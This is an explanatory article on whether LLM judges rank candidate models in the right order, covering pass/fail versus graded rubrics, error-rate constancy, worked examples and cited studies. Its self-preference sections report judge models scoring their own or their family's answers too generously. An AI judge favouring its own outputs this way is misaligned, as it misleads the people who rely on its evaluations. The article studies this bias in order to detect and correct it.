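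Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy for this kind of reason. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, using labeled examples to compare them. In 75.2% of cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the candidates best, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. However, they drew sensitivities and false-pass rates evenly from zero to one, so half of the simulated judges were worse than chance. Part of balanced accuracy's advantage may come from avoiding judges that real evaluators would seldom consider.

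A judge at chance passes all candidates at the same rate, so its pass rates don't reveal their order. Under strong constancy and with unlimited data, the evaluator can rule out such a judge if any two pass rates differ. If all the pass rates are equal, either the judge is at chance or the candidates are equally good.

The sign of J also matters in training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of reinforcement learning in which an unreliable checker rewards a language model's answers. When J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks toward zero. When J is zero, the share drifts without systematic improvement, and when J is negative, it grows until almost every answer is bad. An evaluator who discovers that a judge was worse than chance can reverse the ranking, but a model trained on that judge's judgments has already learned from them.

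If a judge is better than guessing, a smaller J means that more questions are needed to recover the right order. Suppose two candidates with pass rates near one half have true rates 0.05 apart. For the judged gap to reach twice its standard error, a judge with J = 0.7 needs about 1,600 questions per candidate, and a judge with J = 0.1 needs about 80,000. At J = 0.1, the judged gap is only 0.005, so even a slight difference in how the judge treats the two candidates could reverse it.

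In a finite sample, however, a judge's usefulness for comparing models depends on more than J. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on a set of answers of which 8.3% violate a safety policy. The first catches 76% of violations and clears 85% of harmless answers, for a J of 0.61. The second catches 57% and clears 92%, for a J of 0.49. Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better for comparing models, but it also raises more false alarms, which add noise. Their published counts imply that detecting a small difference between models with violation rates near 8.3% would take almost the same number of answers with either judge. If the rates were near 30%, it would take about 22% more answers with the second judge than with the first.

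## Three or more scoring levels: why the order is lost

With a pass/fail rubric, a judge gives good answers a higher average score than bad ones, and the size of that gap doesn't affect the order of the candidates. With a third level, there are two gaps between adjacent levels, and the order can depend on their relative sizes, which can't be determined from the judge's scores.

Vossler and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if a rubric has three or more levels, and every judge satisfies monotonicity and either strong or moderate constancy, the order of some candidates cannot be identified from the distribution of judge scores. This holds whether candidates are ordered by true mean or by the share of their answers at one true level, such as the share of wrong answers.

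Theorem 2 shows only that counterexamples exist. This rules out a general guarantee like the one for two levels, but particular pairs of models can still be ranked. The theorem also applies only to each judge's scores taken separately, and the combinations of scores that several judges give the same answer contain more information.

### Two judges, one set of scores

Suppose the judge scores two new candidates, F and G. F gets the scores 1, 2 and 3 in shares of 0.37, 0.26 and 0.37, and G gets them in shares of 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26. Both average exactly 2, so the leaderboard shows a tie.

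At least two judges could have produced these scores. Both have the first vertex (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and the third vertex (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), so they treat wrong answers alike and complete answers alike. They differ only on partly right answers. A generous judge has the second vertex (0.10, 0.70, 0.20), and a strict judge has (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). Solving γ = Θπ for each judge gives:

| Judge | F's true shares | F's true mean | G's true shares | G's true mean |
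|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.413, 0.200, 0.387 | 1.973 | 0.240, 0.600, 0.160 | 1.920 |
| Strict | 0.387, 0.200, 0.413 | 2.027 | 0.160, 0.600, 0.240 | 2.080 |

F leads if the judge is generous, and G leads if it is strict. A generous judge gives some partly right answers a 3, so both candidates' mean scores are slightly too high. G has three times as many partly right answers as F, so its mean must be lowered more. If the judge is strict, both means must be raised, and G's must be raised more.

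Two judges can differ by an arbitrarily small amount and still imply opposite orders for F and G. If a judge's second vertex is (0.15 − t, 0.70, 0.15 + t), each candidate's true mean is 2 − (8/3)tπ₂, where π₂ is its share of partly right answers. That share is 0.2 for F and 0.6 for G whatever the value of t, so F leads by about 1.07t. F is therefore ahead for any positive t, such as the generous judge's 0.05, and G is ahead for any negative t, such as the strict judge's −0.05.

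Both judges satisfy strong constancy and monotonicity. Both also correctly score 80% of wrong answers, 70% of partly right answers and 80% of complete answers. An evaluator who knew all three rates would still not know which candidate is better.

### The unknown slope

The lines of equal true mean run parallel to the line from θ₂ to the midpoint between θ₁ and θ₃. The generous and strict judges share that midpoint, but their θ₂ vertices lie on opposite sides of the middle, so their lines tilt in opposite directions. The direction of the line through F and G falls between these two, so F has the higher true mean under one judge and G under the other.

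Vossler and colleagues draw a similar picture for the share of wrong answers, π₁. Under strong constancy, only the area of the small triangle (γ, θ₂, θ₃) differs between candidates, so the candidate farther from the side between θ₂ and θ₃ gives more wrong answers. The evaluator needs only the slope of that side to compare the distances, but the slope is unknown, and a different slope can reverse the order.

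Suppose candidate T is at (0.30, 0.48, 0.22) and candidate U is at (0.26, 0.26, 0.48). The generous and strict judges' triangles each cover 41.25% of the simplex.

| Judge | T's small triangle | U's small triangle | T's wrong answers | U's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.121 | 0.110 | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| Strict | 0.088 | 0.099 | 21.3% | 24.0% |

Vossler and colleagues suggest that evaluators usually have better grounds for a belief about the slope than about the exact vertices, because the slope reflects how well the judge separates level 2 from level 3. A rough idea of the slope may be enough to rank the candidates when their distances from the side differ a lot, but for T and U the evaluator would have to know it quite precisely.

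U has the higher true mean under both judges, 2.27 to 1.81 under the generous judge and 2.32 to 1.97 under the strict one. So a reversal in the share of wrong answers does not imply a reversal in the means, and the second part of the theorem needs its own proof.

### The proof for true means

Vossler and colleagues give the proof for three levels. They start from a tie and show that a small change to the judge can break it in either direction.

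1. **Construct a tie.** Take a judge that satisfies monotonicity, with an invertible confusion matrix Θ and no entries equal to zero. Let a = (1, −2, 1), and give two candidates the true shares (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) + (ε/2)a and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) − (ε/2)a, for some small positive ε. Adding a multiple of a moves answers from the middle level to the two ends in equal numbers, so both candidates have a true mean of 2. Their judge score distributions differ by εΘa.

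2. **Change the judge but keep the scores.** Replace Θ with Θ + hΔ, where h is a small number and every column of Δ sums to zero. The columns of the new matrix still sum to one. If h is small enough, all the probabilities stay positive, monotonicity still holds, and the true shares that would explain the old scores stay positive too. The new judge could therefore have produced the same scores.

3. **Find how the gap changes.** Under the new judge, the first candidate's lead in true mean is (1, 2, 3) · (Θ + hΔ)⁻¹(εΘa). This is zero at h = 0, and its derivative there is −ε v·(Δa), where v is the vector of weights defined by Θᵀv = (1, 2, 3).

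4. **Choose a change that matters.** Write v̄ for the average of the three weights, and let the entry of Δ in row i and column m be (vᵢ − v̄)aₘ. Each column sums to zero, as step 2 requires. Since a·a = 6, the derivative becomes −6ε times the sum of the squares (vᵢ − v̄)². That sum could be zero only if all three weights were equal. But then v·θ₁, v·θ₂ and v·θ₃ would be equal as well, and they have to be 1, 2 and 3.

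The derivative is therefore negative. A small positive h puts the second candidate ahead, and a small negative h puts the first ahead, with the same judge scores in both cases.

Adding judges doesn't help if the evaluator uses only their separate score distributions. Vossler and colleagues state this without details, but we can see why from F and G. Suppose we move every judge's second vertex from θ₂ to θ₂ + (θ₃ − θ₁)/15 and change every candidate's true shares from (π₁, π₂, π₃) to (π₁ + π₂/15, π₂, π₃ − π₂/15). The two changes cancel in γ = π₁θ₁ + π₂θ₂ + π₃θ₃, so every judge's scores for every candidate stay the same. But each true mean falls by 2π₂/15, which is 0.027 for F and 0.08 for G. This holds for any number of judges, as long as the new vertices and shares are valid.

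### When a pair can still be ranked

A candidate's true mean is v·γ, so F's lead over G is

v · (γ(F) − γ(G)).

The evaluator knows the difference in brackets but not v. A judge is *admissible* if it satisfies the assumptions and its triangle contains every candidate. The order of a pair is identifiable if and only if this product has the same sign for every admissible judge. For F and G the difference is 0.11 × (1, −2, 1), so F leads when the weight on a 2 is below the midpoint of the other two weights, and G leads when it is above. F therefore leads under the generous judge, whose weights are 0.70, 1.79 and 3.37, and G leads under the strict judge, whose weights are 0.63, 2.21 and 3.30.

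It is tempting to think that a pair is settled when one candidate has uniformly higher scores, meaning fewer 1s and more 3s. Consider a judge with the vertices (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). This judge looks reasonable, because each better level of answer gets fewer 1s and more 3s. Suppose it scores two candidates, X and Y:

| | Judge's shares | Judged average | True shares | True mean |
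|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.39, 0.18, 0.43 | 2.04 | 0.42, 0.20, 0.38 | 1.96 |
| Y | 0.44, 0.14, 0.42 | 1.98 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 2.00 |

X has uniformly higher scores, yet Y is better. The judge's weights are v = (0.6, −1.4, 4.6). It gives a 2 to 20% of wrong answers and 20% of complete ones, but to only 10% of partly right ones, so extra 2s are a sign of fewer partly right answers. The gap can be written as

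(v₂ − v₁) × (X's extra share of 2s and 3s) + (v₃ − v₂) × (X's extra share of 3s),

which is −2 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.01 = −0.04. The tempting rule is valid when the weights rise from 1 to 3 for every admissible judge, since both terms are then positive or zero. But a real judge can break this condition: the measured weights for Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same dip in the middle.

Some pairs can be ranked with no more than strong constancy and monotonicity. Suppose that one candidate receives 1s at a rate a and the other at a lower rate b. Consider a judge that gives nearly all wrong answers a 1 and almost no complete answers a 1. There are two extreme ways for it to treat partly right answers:

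- If it gives nearly all of them a 1, the rate of 1s measures how many answers are not complete. The candidate with fewer 1s then has a true mean of at least about 3 − 2b, and the other has at most about 3 − a.
- If it gives almost none of them a 1, the rate of 1s measures how many answers are wrong. The two limits are then about 2 − b and 3 − 2a.

The candidate with fewer 1s must be better if it receives 1s at most half as often as the other candidate (a ≥ 2b) and avoids them at least twice as often (1 − b ≥ 2(1 − a)). Checking the judges between these extremes reveals no other way to reverse the order.

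On the conversation benchmark MTBench, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored the five candidates outside its own model family. If we treat the merged three-level scale as a real one, the rule settles only three of the ten pairs, placing Llama 13B below Vicuna 13B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It does not settle Alpaca 13B against GPT-4, although Alpaca gets far more bottom scores, because the monotonicity condition still allows strange judges that mostly give partly right answers a 3 and complete answers a 2.

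If an evaluator assumes that the judge's average score also rises with the true level, the same argument works with that average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, in place of the rate at which a candidate avoids 1s. This settles six of the ten pairs, those that match one of the two weakest candidates with one of the three strongest, but leaves the order within each group open. These calculations treat the observed shares as exact and assume that merging the levels has not broken strong constancy.

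Well-separated candidates are therefore safer to rank in practice. When one candidate receives mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, only a very odd judge could reverse their order. Vossler and colleagues add that such a ranking may be evident even if constancy fails. Fewer judges are also admissible when the candidates are far apart. However, the direction of the separation also matters. F and G are not especially close in the simplex, but they differ in how often they get a middle score rather than in whether their scores are high or low.

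### The numbers attached to the levels

A perfect judge would remove all of these doubts about errors, but the order of the means could still depend on the numbers attached to the levels. Suppose the true shares are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) for one candidate and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for another:

| Values of the three levels | First candidate's mean | Second candidate's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
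| 1, 2, 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

All three sets of values put the levels in the same order. They differ in how much better a complete answer is than a partly right one, which the rubric may never have specified. As with a judge's unequal steps, the candidates' order stays the same for all rising values only if one candidate has at least as many answers as the other at level 2 or above and at least as many at level 3.

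The general argument comes from economics. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, studied surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. They concluded that such surveys are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness without assuming a particular shape for its distribution.

Their argument goes further than the choice between 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, because they treat each category as a range on a continuous scale. Bond and Lang's 2014 draft includes an example with two groups:

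| | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Second group | 15% | 30% | 55% |

The first group has the higher average score whatever rising values are given to the three categories. But suppose that happiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group, and that everyone moves up a category at the same two points, 0 and 1. Average happiness is then −0.18 in the first group and −0.14 in the second. The first group has fewer people in the middle category, so its curve must be wider. More than half of each group is below zero, so the wider curve has the lower average.

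This problem arises even when everyone reports their happiness accurately. Bond and Lang call their critique purely statistical and say it applies to any scale that represents something continuous with a few ordered categories, such as cleanliness grades for restaurants. They see two possible solutions, tying the scale to some measurable outcome or agreeing on which scales are plausible. But tying the scale to different outcomes may lead to different rankings.

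How much this matters for language models depends on what the rubric's numbers mean. If the evaluator has decided that going from wrong to partly right is worth exactly as much as going from partly right to complete, the true mean is the right quantity to rank by and the objection doesn't apply. If the numbers are only labels, a ranking by averages depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, however good the judge is.

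A pass/fail rubric avoids this problem, because any values that score a pass above a fail give the same order. But someone still has to decide what counts as a pass, and that choice can reverse the order. The first candidate in the table of means wins by 40% to 20% if only complete answers pass, but loses by 60% to 80% if partly right answers pass too.

### Is pass/fail better?

Many practitioners already advise against finer scales. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, recommend pass/fail judgments over 1–5 ratings. *30th October 2024*, an entry on Simon Willison's blog, summarizes Husain's method, in which one expert decides whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and explains the decision in a written critique. The critique keeps detail that a pass/fail verdict alone leaves out. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Eugene Yan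 reports that it is hard to get either people or language models to use a 1–5 scale consistently. Vossler and colleagues describe the preference for two levels as "folk wisdom" and offer their theorems as a formal basis for it.

Practitioners worry that judges use fine scales inconsistently, whereas Theorem 2 applies even to a judge that is perfectly consistent and has scored unlimited answers. There is good evidence for this worry. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and found that their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale.

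The numbers on the scale also affect the judge's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical ranges, then converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–5 range. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, the most common score was 7.0 rather than the maximum, perhaps because of a bias toward round numbers. Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the range. None of the ranges was pass/fail, and the main experiment scored answers from only one model, so it could not show whether a ranking would change. The results do suggest that a judge's vertices move with the choice of scale. F and G can change places when a judge moves a tenth of its scores for partly right answers from 3 to 1.

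Direct comparisons of rankings are more reassuring about multi-level scales. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which concerns research-level mathematics, reports rank correlations of 0.961 and 0.954 between a 1–10 judging prompt and a pass/fail one. This agreement suggests that large reversals were uncommon on that task, but it doesn't prove that either ranking is correct, since the judge could make related mistakes in both formats.

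*ARE-bench* (2026) reports a result that fits the two-level theorem. Two judges gave pass/fail verdicts on the same 9,874 checklist items. One passed 82% and the other 88%, yet their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.96. We would expect this if each judge's errors were roughly constant across models, although the comparison used only 20 tasks and no human labels.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) recommends a 1–5 or 0–100 scale, but for a different purpose than ranking models. It used judges to pick the best of several answers to each prompt as training data. With pass/fail verdicts, the top score was tied for 77–78% of prompts, so most picks were made by chance. A 0–100 scale reduced this to 40–47%. However, ties between single answers matter much less when models are ranked by their pass rates over thousands of answers. Even for selecting training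 data, the paper could not detect any ordering of the formats from the models trained on the selected answers.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with 12 human raters on three scales. The intraclass correlation between their scores, which equals 1 when the scores match exactly, was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. But agreement was highest with the 0–10 scale on MT-Bench, and with the 0–100 scale on a test of sentence similarity. The study did not include a pass/fail scale or measure whether the judges ranked models in the right order. One judge can match people's scores less closely than another and still rank models better.

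These experiments therefore do not show which format most often recovers the true order of models. To find out, researchers would have to score the same candidates in several formats and compare each ranking with a trusted one. For now, the case for pass/fail is mainly theoretical, and it is strongest when the evaluator cares about one clear threshold and the candidates are close.

Evaluators should also choose the threshold before the judge starts scoring. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which ranked judges rather than candidates, researchers converted verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 into two levels after scoring and counted every 0.5 as correct. Judges that had often given a 0.5 gained up to 13 percentage points, and the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.03.

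For more detail than one verdict, an evaluator can ask two pass/fail questions, whether the answer is at least partly right and whether it is complete. On a three-level rubric scored 1, 2 and 3, the true mean is one plus the two true pass rates. If the judge's error rates on each question are the same for every candidate, its pass rates rank the candidates correctly on each question. A candidate that beats another on both questions then has the higher true mean, even with different scores for the levels, as long as higher levels score more. If each candidate wins on one question, the order of the means depends on how the judge's discrimination J on the first question compares with its J on the second, which the pass rates don't determine.

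## When a judge's errors differ between candidates

The guarantee that pass/fail scores put candidates in their true order depends on strong constancy, which means the judge has the same sensitivity and the same false-pass rate for every candidate. When these rates differ, the order can be wrong. Suppose candidate V answers 70% of questions correctly and candidate W answers 65% correctly. The judge passes 20% of each candidate's wrong answers, but 80% of V's correct answers and 90% of W's. It then passes 62% of V's answers overall and 65.5% of W's, so W ranks above V even though V is more accurate.

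| | True pass rate | Sensitivity | False-pass rate | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.620 |
| W | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.655 |

This judge is much better than chance on both candidates, yet it ranks the worse one first. A sensitivity of 0.85 for W would have been enough to produce this wrong order. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that the same problem arises when a company compares two versions of a product. If the judge's accuracy differs between the versions, the measured difference can have the wrong sign, and adding test tasks only makes the biased estimate more precise.

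The judged gap is the sum of two terms. The first is the true gap multiplied by the judge's discrimination J on W, here 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The second is the judge's extra leniency toward V, averaged over V's answers:

π(V) × (sensitivity for V − sensitivity for W) + (1 − π(V)) × (false-pass rate for V − false-pass rate for W).

In the example, this is 0.70 × (−0.10) = −0.07, so the judged gap is −0.035. A weaker judge shrinks the first term but not necessarily the second, so a small inconsistency can outweigh a real difference in quality.

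### The conditions for a correct order

Theorem 4 of Vossler and colleagues gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one pass/fail judge to preserve the true order, whatever the candidates' true pass rates are. For every two neighbors in the true ranking:

- The judge's false-pass rate for the better candidate must be at least as high as for the worse one.
- Its sensitivity for the better candidate must be at least as high as for the worse one.
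- Its sensitivity for the better candidate must exceed its false-pass rate for the worse one.

The published theorem adds two clauses about ties, but they follow from the third condition.

The proof relies on the judged gap being linear in each of the two true pass rates. The possible pairs of rates form a triangle with three corners. Where both candidates are always wrong, the judged gap is the difference in their false-pass rates, better minus worse. Where both are always right, it is the difference in their sensitivities, again better minus worse. Where the better candidate is always right and the worse one always wrong, it is the sensitivity for the better minus the false-pass rate for the worse. Any pair with a true difference in quality is a weighted average of the corners, with some weight on the third. If the gap is positive at the third corner and never negative at the other two,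 it is therefore positive for every such pair.

So a judge can be inconsistent and still order two candidates correctly, as long as its inconsistency favors the better one. This doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know which candidate is better. The correct order is guaranteed whichever candidate is better only if the first two conditions hold in both directions, which requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and the same false-pass rate for both candidates. Constancy is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for a guarantee that covers all true pass rates.

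Such a guarantee is demanding because it must cover candidates that are almost tied. In the example, the judge would still rank V above W if W's true pass rate were below 60%, even though the judge's sensitivity differs by 10 percentage points between the two.

### Why hiding the names is not enough

A judge that never sees the candidates' names can still violate constancy, because candidates write different kinds of answers. Suppose the judge passes 95% of good short answers and 75% of good long ones, no matter who wrote them. If 25% of V's good answers are short and 75% of W's good answers are short, the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for V and 0.90 for W, as in the table.

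Question difficulty could have a similar effect. Strong candidates solve hard questions that weak ones miss, and a judge may fail to recognize a correct solution to a problem it cannot solve itself. Its sensitivity would then tend to be lowest for the best candidates, which can reverse the ranking.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies this problem for agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks through a series of actions. Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once, on hand-labeled *trajectories* (records of an agent's actions on one task), and then use those rates to correct every agent's score. The correction subtracts the false-pass rate from the judged pass rate and divides the result by J.

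Write s₀, f₀ and J₀ for the shared sensitivity, false-pass rate and discrimination, and s and f for the judge's actual rates on one agent whose true success rate is π. With unlimited data, the corrected score differs from π by

B = [π(s − s₀) + (1 − π)(f − f₀)] / J₀.

The order of two agents reverses exactly when the worse agent's B exceeds the better agent's B by more than the true gap between them. If an evaluator corrected the scores of V and W with a shared sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-pass rate of 0.20, B would be about −0.054 for V and 0.05 for W, and the corrected scores would be about 0.65 for V and 0.70 for W. The two values of B differ by 0.104, which exceeds the true gap of 0.05. As long as J₀ is positive, a shared correction can't change the order of the agents, so the uncorrected leaderboard is wrong under the same condition.

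This bias appears when an agent produces unusually many of the trajectories that the judge scores especially strictly or leniently, unless the errors on good and bad trajectories happen to cancel. Low accuracy alone does not cause it.

### Evidence from web agents

To see how well judges recognize success, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents that use websites, and experts marked which ones had succeeded. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges on these data. It divided the trajectories into thirds by length and found that the judges missed far more of the long successes (the last third includes trajectories that reached a length cap):

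| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, long or capped third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

A judge with AER's rates would pass 84% of the successes of an agent that succeeds only on short trajectories, but only 51% for an agent whose successes are split equally between the shortest and longest thirds. The analysis also estimated each judge's error rates from all agents but one and used them to correct the remaining agent's score. The errors in the corrected success rates ranged from −0.186 to +0.097.

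Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show length alone causes the drop. Long trajectories may also come from harder tasks. The expert labels are also imperfect. When a second annotator labeled one agent's trajectories on one benchmark, the two annotators agreed on 89.3% of them. If few long trajectories succeed, failures that experts mislabeled as successes could make up a sizable share of the apparent successes and lower the measured sensitivity.

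Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict could widen the difference. If a judge passes each short success with probability 0.84 and each long one with probability 0.18, a majority of three independent verdicts would pass 93% of the short successes and 9% of the long ones.

Ameur and colleagues also simulated a benchmark with four agents, partly based on real data. They corrected the scores with the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration trajectories, so any remaining error came from applying those averages to other agents. The corrected scores never recovered the full ranking in 250 repetitions. The bias reached 0.245 for one agent, and its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. Using the judge's error rates for each kind of trajectory instead reduced the average error from 0.168 to 0.018. Methods that had people label a random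 sample of each agent's trajectories did almost as well and usually recovered the ranking. Because the researchers chose how the agents and the judge's errors would differ, the simulation shows how badly a shared correction can fail, but not how often it does.

### A reversal on real answers

A comparison of two real models resembles the example of V and W closely. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplies the truth. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. For biology questions and the judge Mistral Large, the results were:

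| | True pass rate | Sensitivity | False-pass rate | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.652 | 0.699 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.718 | 0.988 | 0.605 | 0.826 |

Fiedler estimated the error rates on a third of the questions and the pass rates on the rest. Gemma was better by 5 percentage points, but the judge put Qwen ahead by 13 because it rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates increased Qwen's false lead to 33 points, because this correction divides the judged gap by Qwen's J, which was only 0.38. The 95% interval for that lead, from 19 to 49 points, excluded any lead for Gemma.

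In mathematics, Gemma led Qwen by only 0.3 points. Mistral Large's scores put Qwen ahead by 4.6 points, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie. The interval for the difference in J between the models included zero, so the usual statistical check would not have ruled out equal error rates for both. When two models are this close, even a modest difference in the judge's error rates is enough to put the wrong one ahead.

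Fiedler tested two judges on four subjects, and in five of the eight cases the judge scored the weaker model higher. The test was hard because Fiedler chose the models for their similar performance. But some of the accurate results were lucky. In law, Gemma's true lead was 2.6 points, and Mistral Large gave it a lead of 2.5. With a J of only 0.14 to 0.18, a judge with constant errors would have shrunk that lead to about 0.4 points. Mistral Large overestimated both models by a similar amount, so its errors canceled.

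### Judges and their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or those of its model family, too generously. It is hard to detect from scores alone. On MTBench, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its top score to 65% of the conversations by the older Claude v1 and 55% of those by GPT-4. GPT-4o mini gave its top score to 62% and 61%, respectively. Vossler and colleagues take these figures as a sign of self-preference, but each percentage comes from fewer than 85 conversations, so chance could explain the difference. Even a reliable difference between the two judges would not show which was more accurate.

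Judges also make mistakes on hard questions regardless of which model answered them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge favors its own wrong answer with a baseline of how often it favors a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges decide whether answers met requirements that a program could check. They measured self-preference by dividing each judge's false-pass rate on its own answers by its average false-pass rate on answers from unrelated models. Under strong constancy this ratio would be 1. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench it was 20 for GPT-5, even though 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. It was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 12B. On IFEval, which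 tests whether models follow simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from 1.

A large ratio can produce only a small error in the score. If a judge passes 1% of other models' bad answers and 20% of its own, and 80% of its own answers are good, its judged pass rate for itself is about 4 points too high. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, measured against a majority vote of five judges rather than the truth. The two Llama judges graded their own answers more strictly than those of other models, so self-preference doesn't always raise a score.

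A judge may favor its own answers because it recognizes its own style, or because it overlooks the same mistakes when judging as it did when writing. Either one breaks strong constancy, and both can happen even when the author's name is hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and that hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias.

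*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on a task with no right answers, in which judges scored selections rather than written text. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. Judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding names is therefore worthwhile, though it may do less for written answers because the text itself can carry traces of its author.

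Moderate constancy allows a judge to favor its own answers, but not those of other models. Pombal and colleagues found similar favoritism toward other models in the judge's family, which would violate moderate constancy. An evaluator can also discard a judge's scores for its family, as Vossler and colleagues did, but the favoritism may extend beyond the family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that behave similarly to them. Family membership also does not always predict which models a judge will favor. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Gemma 4 31B passed 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of those by Gemma 3, a model from its own family.

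Vossler and colleagues tested how much a strong family preference could distort a ranking by adding one artificially on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Whenever a judge failed or abstained on an answer from its own family, they changed the verdict to a pass with probability 0.8. The ranking by simple averages then had a correlation of 0.680 with the true ranking, compared with 0.922 in their main experiment, which had no added bias.

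### Merging levels can break constancy

A judge can violate constancy on a pass/fail rubric even if it treats all answers of the same quality alike, whichever candidate wrote them. Suppose answers fall into three quality levels, and the judge passes 5% of answers at level 1, 50% at level 2 and 95% at level 3. The evaluator counts levels 2 and 3 as good.

| | True shares at levels 1, 2, 3 | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Judged pass rate |
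|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.590 |
| Second candidate | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.455 |

The second candidate has more good answers, but the judge scores the first much higher. The judge satisfies strong constancy on the three-level scale, but no longer does when levels 2 and 3 are combined as "good", because the candidates have different proportions of borderline and excellent answers. Its false-pass rate is 0.05 for both candidates, so the entire reversal comes from the difference in sensitivity.

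The judge's passes rise by 0.45 with each true level, so they correctly rank the candidates by true mean, which is 2.2 for the first candidate and 1.9 for the second. But they give the wrong ranking for what the evaluator asked, which is how many answers reach level 2.

A pass/fail rubric therefore only moves the difficulty of having three or more levels into the assumption that the judge's error rates are constant across candidates. That assumption is safest when the judge treats all good answers alike and all bad answers alike. A judge comes closer to this when checking a clear-cut requirement, such as containing no commas, than when judging whether an answer is helpful overall. When quality varies among the good answers or among the bad ones, the assumption requires either that the judge ignore this variation or that the candidates have suitably similar mixtures of answers.

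### Checking constancy without labels

An evaluator without any labels can sometimes detect a violation of strong constancy. Suppose answers are either good or bad, but the judge has three verdicts: pass, fail and abstain. The shares of each verdict a candidate receives define a point in a triangle. Under strong constancy, every candidate's point is a mixture of the same two points, one for the judge's verdict rates on bad answers and one for its rates on good answers, so all the candidates must lie on the line segment between them.

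For example, suppose the judge passes, fails and abstains on bad answers at rates of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and on good answers at rates of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Three candidates would receive these verdicts:

| True pass rate | Pass | Fail | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

For every 12 percentage points the pass rate rises, the abstention rate falls by 2. If the judge passed 62% of the middle candidate's answers but abstained on 25%, the three candidates' rates would not lie on a line, and no single confusion matrix with two true levels could produce them. With real data, the evaluator would also have to allow for sampling error.

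This test needs more possible verdicts than true levels, and it fails if the judge's errors differ between candidates or the assumed number of true levels is wrong. When the MTBench scores are merged into three levels, the shares of bottom and top scores that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave Alpaca 13B fall between those it gave Llama 13B and GPT-4. With two true levels and constant errors, Alpaca's share of middle scores would also have to fall between those of the other two models, which are 14% and 8%, but it is 41%. Either the conversations have more than two levels of quality, which seems likely, or the judge's errors differ between candidates.

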